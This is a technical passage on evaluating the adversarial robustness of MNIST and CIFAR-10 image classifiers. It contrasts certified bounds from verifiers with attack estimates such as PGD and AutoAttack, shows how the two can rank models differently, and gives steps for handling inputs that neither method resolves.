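Training to reduce the loss found by an attack need not reduce the verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss, so an adversarially trained network may be robust without being easy to verify. Training to reduce the upper bound also forces the worst-case loss down and leaves less room between the attack loss and the bound. This benefit may be limited to the verifier used in training. For Zhang and colleagues' interval-trained network, CROWN gave a much lower certified accuracy than interval bounds did.

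Two of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks have the same architecture but different training, so they show the trade-off at ε = 0.1.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | PGD | After the solver's attacks | Certified by the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-programming bounds | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 95.62 |
| Adversarial examples | 99.04 | 95.90 | 95.79 | 92.79 |

Certified training closed the gap but lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.93 points. The PGD estimates differ by a single image. The comparison may understate the benefit of certified training, because the adversarially trained network was also trained with a penalty that favours small weights, and Tjeng and colleagues found that networks with many zero weights are easier to verify.

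The network with certified training is easier to verify because more of its units are stable and the solver can rule out more wrong classes in advance, an average of 6.6 compared with 3.1. This stability is closely tied to the training radius. The number of ReLUs that might switch state rises abruptly once the radius passes 0.102, so a narrow gap at ε = 0.1 does not imply a narrow gap at 0.12.

Certified training lowers ordinary accuracy because it penalizes loose bounds as if they were real weaknesses, so the network has to give up functions that are robust but hard to bound. For the small MNIST network, ordinary accuracy falls from 98.11% when trained for ε = 0.1 to 95.77%, 88.60% and 73.87% when trained for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Part of this fall would occur under any robust training, since larger radii make the task harder.

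On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the loss of accuracy on unaltered images is large. The residual network with a certified accuracy of 22.40% labels only 27.07% of unaltered images correctly. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network labels 87.14% of them correctly, and its attack estimate of 44.04% under AutoAttack is still higher than the certified network's accuracy on unaltered images.

The leading attack estimates and certificates at this radius also come from different models. By 2024 the top models on RobustBench had AutoAttack estimates above 70%, while the best certified accuracy from methods without random sampling was about 40%, from networks designed for certification. The difference of about 30 points is therefore not the gap of any one network, and it doesn't measure how many adversarial examples AutoAttack missed. Similarly, the residual network's certificate is 21.64 points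 below the Madry network's AutoAttack estimate, but its own gap is at most 0.46 points.

### Ranking models by one bound or the other

The choice of bound can change which of two models looks more robust. At ε = 0.3, Kolter and Wong's certificates gave the small convolutional MNIST network a higher score than the large one, 64.97% to 58.02%, because the small network was easier to verify. PGD reversed the order, with 80.30% for the large network and 77.30% for the small one. The complete verifier confirmed that the large network is more robust, with a robust accuracy of at least 75.81%, compared with exactly 74.21% for the small one. The large network's lead is therefore at least 1.60 percentage points, compared with 3.00 under PGD.

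Tjeng and colleagues deliberately produced a similar distortion with the 500-unit MNIST network. They set 80% of the weights in its first layer and 25% of those in its second to zero, then rescaled the rest. Certified accuracy rose from 69.19% to 81.74%, while the upper bound from the solver's adversarial examples fell from 85.64% to 84.97%. The sparse network may therefore be slightly less robust than the original, despite its much higher certified accuracy. Most of the increase could be due to the solver finishing more often.

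Attack estimates have the opposite bias, because they favour networks that are hard to attack. Lee and Chandrakasan compared CIFAR-10 networks of different widths under ℓ2 perturbations of size 1. Under ordinary PGD, the network 16 times as wide as the narrowest was 10.14 points more accurate. After they corrected the loss and smoothed the non-differentiable units, the advantage shrank to 0.41 points. Removing weights from a large network seemed to reduce its robustness by more than 25 points under PGD, but by less than one point under the corrected attack. In both cases, the differences under ordinary PGD mostly reflected how often the cross-entropy gradient vanished.

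Supporters of ranking models by their certificates can point out that no later attack can lower a valid certificate, whereas an attack estimate can fall sharply, as it did for many of the defences that Athalye and colleagues examined. An image whose robustness is unproved is of no use to a user who needs a guarantee, even if the image is robust, so it is appropriate to penalise a model for being hard to verify.

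The main argument for attack estimates is that many robust networks are too hard for any current verifier to handle. Ranking these networks by their certificates would place nearly all of them at zero and discourage designs that are robust but hard to bound. Certificates also change when verifiers improve. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the certificate for the small convolutional MNIST network rose from 15.8% to 72.7% without any change to the network's weights. When several different attacks agree closely, the attack estimate is probably the better guide to which training method produces more robust networks.

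An evaluator with both bounds can use them together to compare models. One model is certainly more robust than another on the test images if its certified accuracy exceeds the other's attack estimate. The table applies this rule to Tjeng and colleagues' five MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, using intervals from the complete verifier.

| Network and training | PGD | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, linear-programming bounds | 97.38 | 97.26 to 97.27 |
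| Small convolutional, linear-programming bounds | 95.89 | 95.62 |
| Small convolutional, adversarial examples | 95.90 | 92.79 to 95.79 |
| Two layers of 200 units, adversarial examples | 90.97 | 90.26 |
| One layer of 500 units, semidefinite bounds | 88.49 | 69.19 to 85.64 |

Nine of the ten pairs have a definite order. The exception is the two small convolutional networks, which PGD and the certificates rank differently. Their intervals overlap, so we cannot tell from this evidence which is more robust.

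### What to do with unresolved inputs

Before doing more work, the evaluator should confirm that both results concern the same network, images and threat model, then list each unresolved input. The following steps are ordered from least to most effort.

1. Run a stronger attack on the unresolved inputs only. The list is usually much shorter than the test set, so the evaluator can afford targeted losses, many output-diversified restarts and a gradient-free attack. Images with a small remaining margin are good candidates for extra runs.
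2. Run a longer or different verification on those that survive, starting with the images whose lower bounds are closest to zero. A complete verifier may also find adversarial examples that the attack missed.
3. Report whatever remains as an interval, with the number of unresolved inputs and the limits on computing time.

Past running times help to decide whether a longer verification is worthwhile. For the large MNIST network trained for ε = 0.1, the solver needed at most one linear program in its search for 99% of the images, but 20,784 for the hardest. It left only one image in 10,000 unresolved, so giving that image more time would add little to the total running time. For the 500-unit network, a tenth of the images needed more than 17,000 linear programs each, so a modest increase in the limit would probably resolve only some of them. Extra time also becomes less useful with faster verifiers.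 On three sets of 100 CIFAR-10 problems, β-CROWN solved more than 90% within ten seconds, but on two of the sets 2% or 3% remained unsolved after an hour.

How much of the gap to close depends on the question. To determine which of the two small convolutional networks is more robust, the evaluator would have to work on the 300 images left unresolved for the adversarially trained one. Finding adversarial examples for 18 of them would show that this network is less robust than the other, and proving robustness for 284 would show that it is more robust. It makes sense to search for adversarial examples first, because that requires far fewer successes and each attempt takes less compute. If neither effort succeeds, the evaluator still can't tell which network is more robust.

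Leaving the unresolved inputs out of the calculation assumes that they are robust at the same rate as the resolved ones. For the 500-unit network, the two verifiers together prove 7,291 images robust, 1,436 are misclassified or have an adversarial example, and 1,273 are unresolved. Dividing the proofs by the resolved images alone gives 83.5%, but this is not a reliable estimate of robust accuracy because the unresolved images are not a random sample. For every one of them, an attack failed to find an adversarial example and neither verifier found a proof. The evidence shows only that robust accuracy is between 72.91% and 85.64%.
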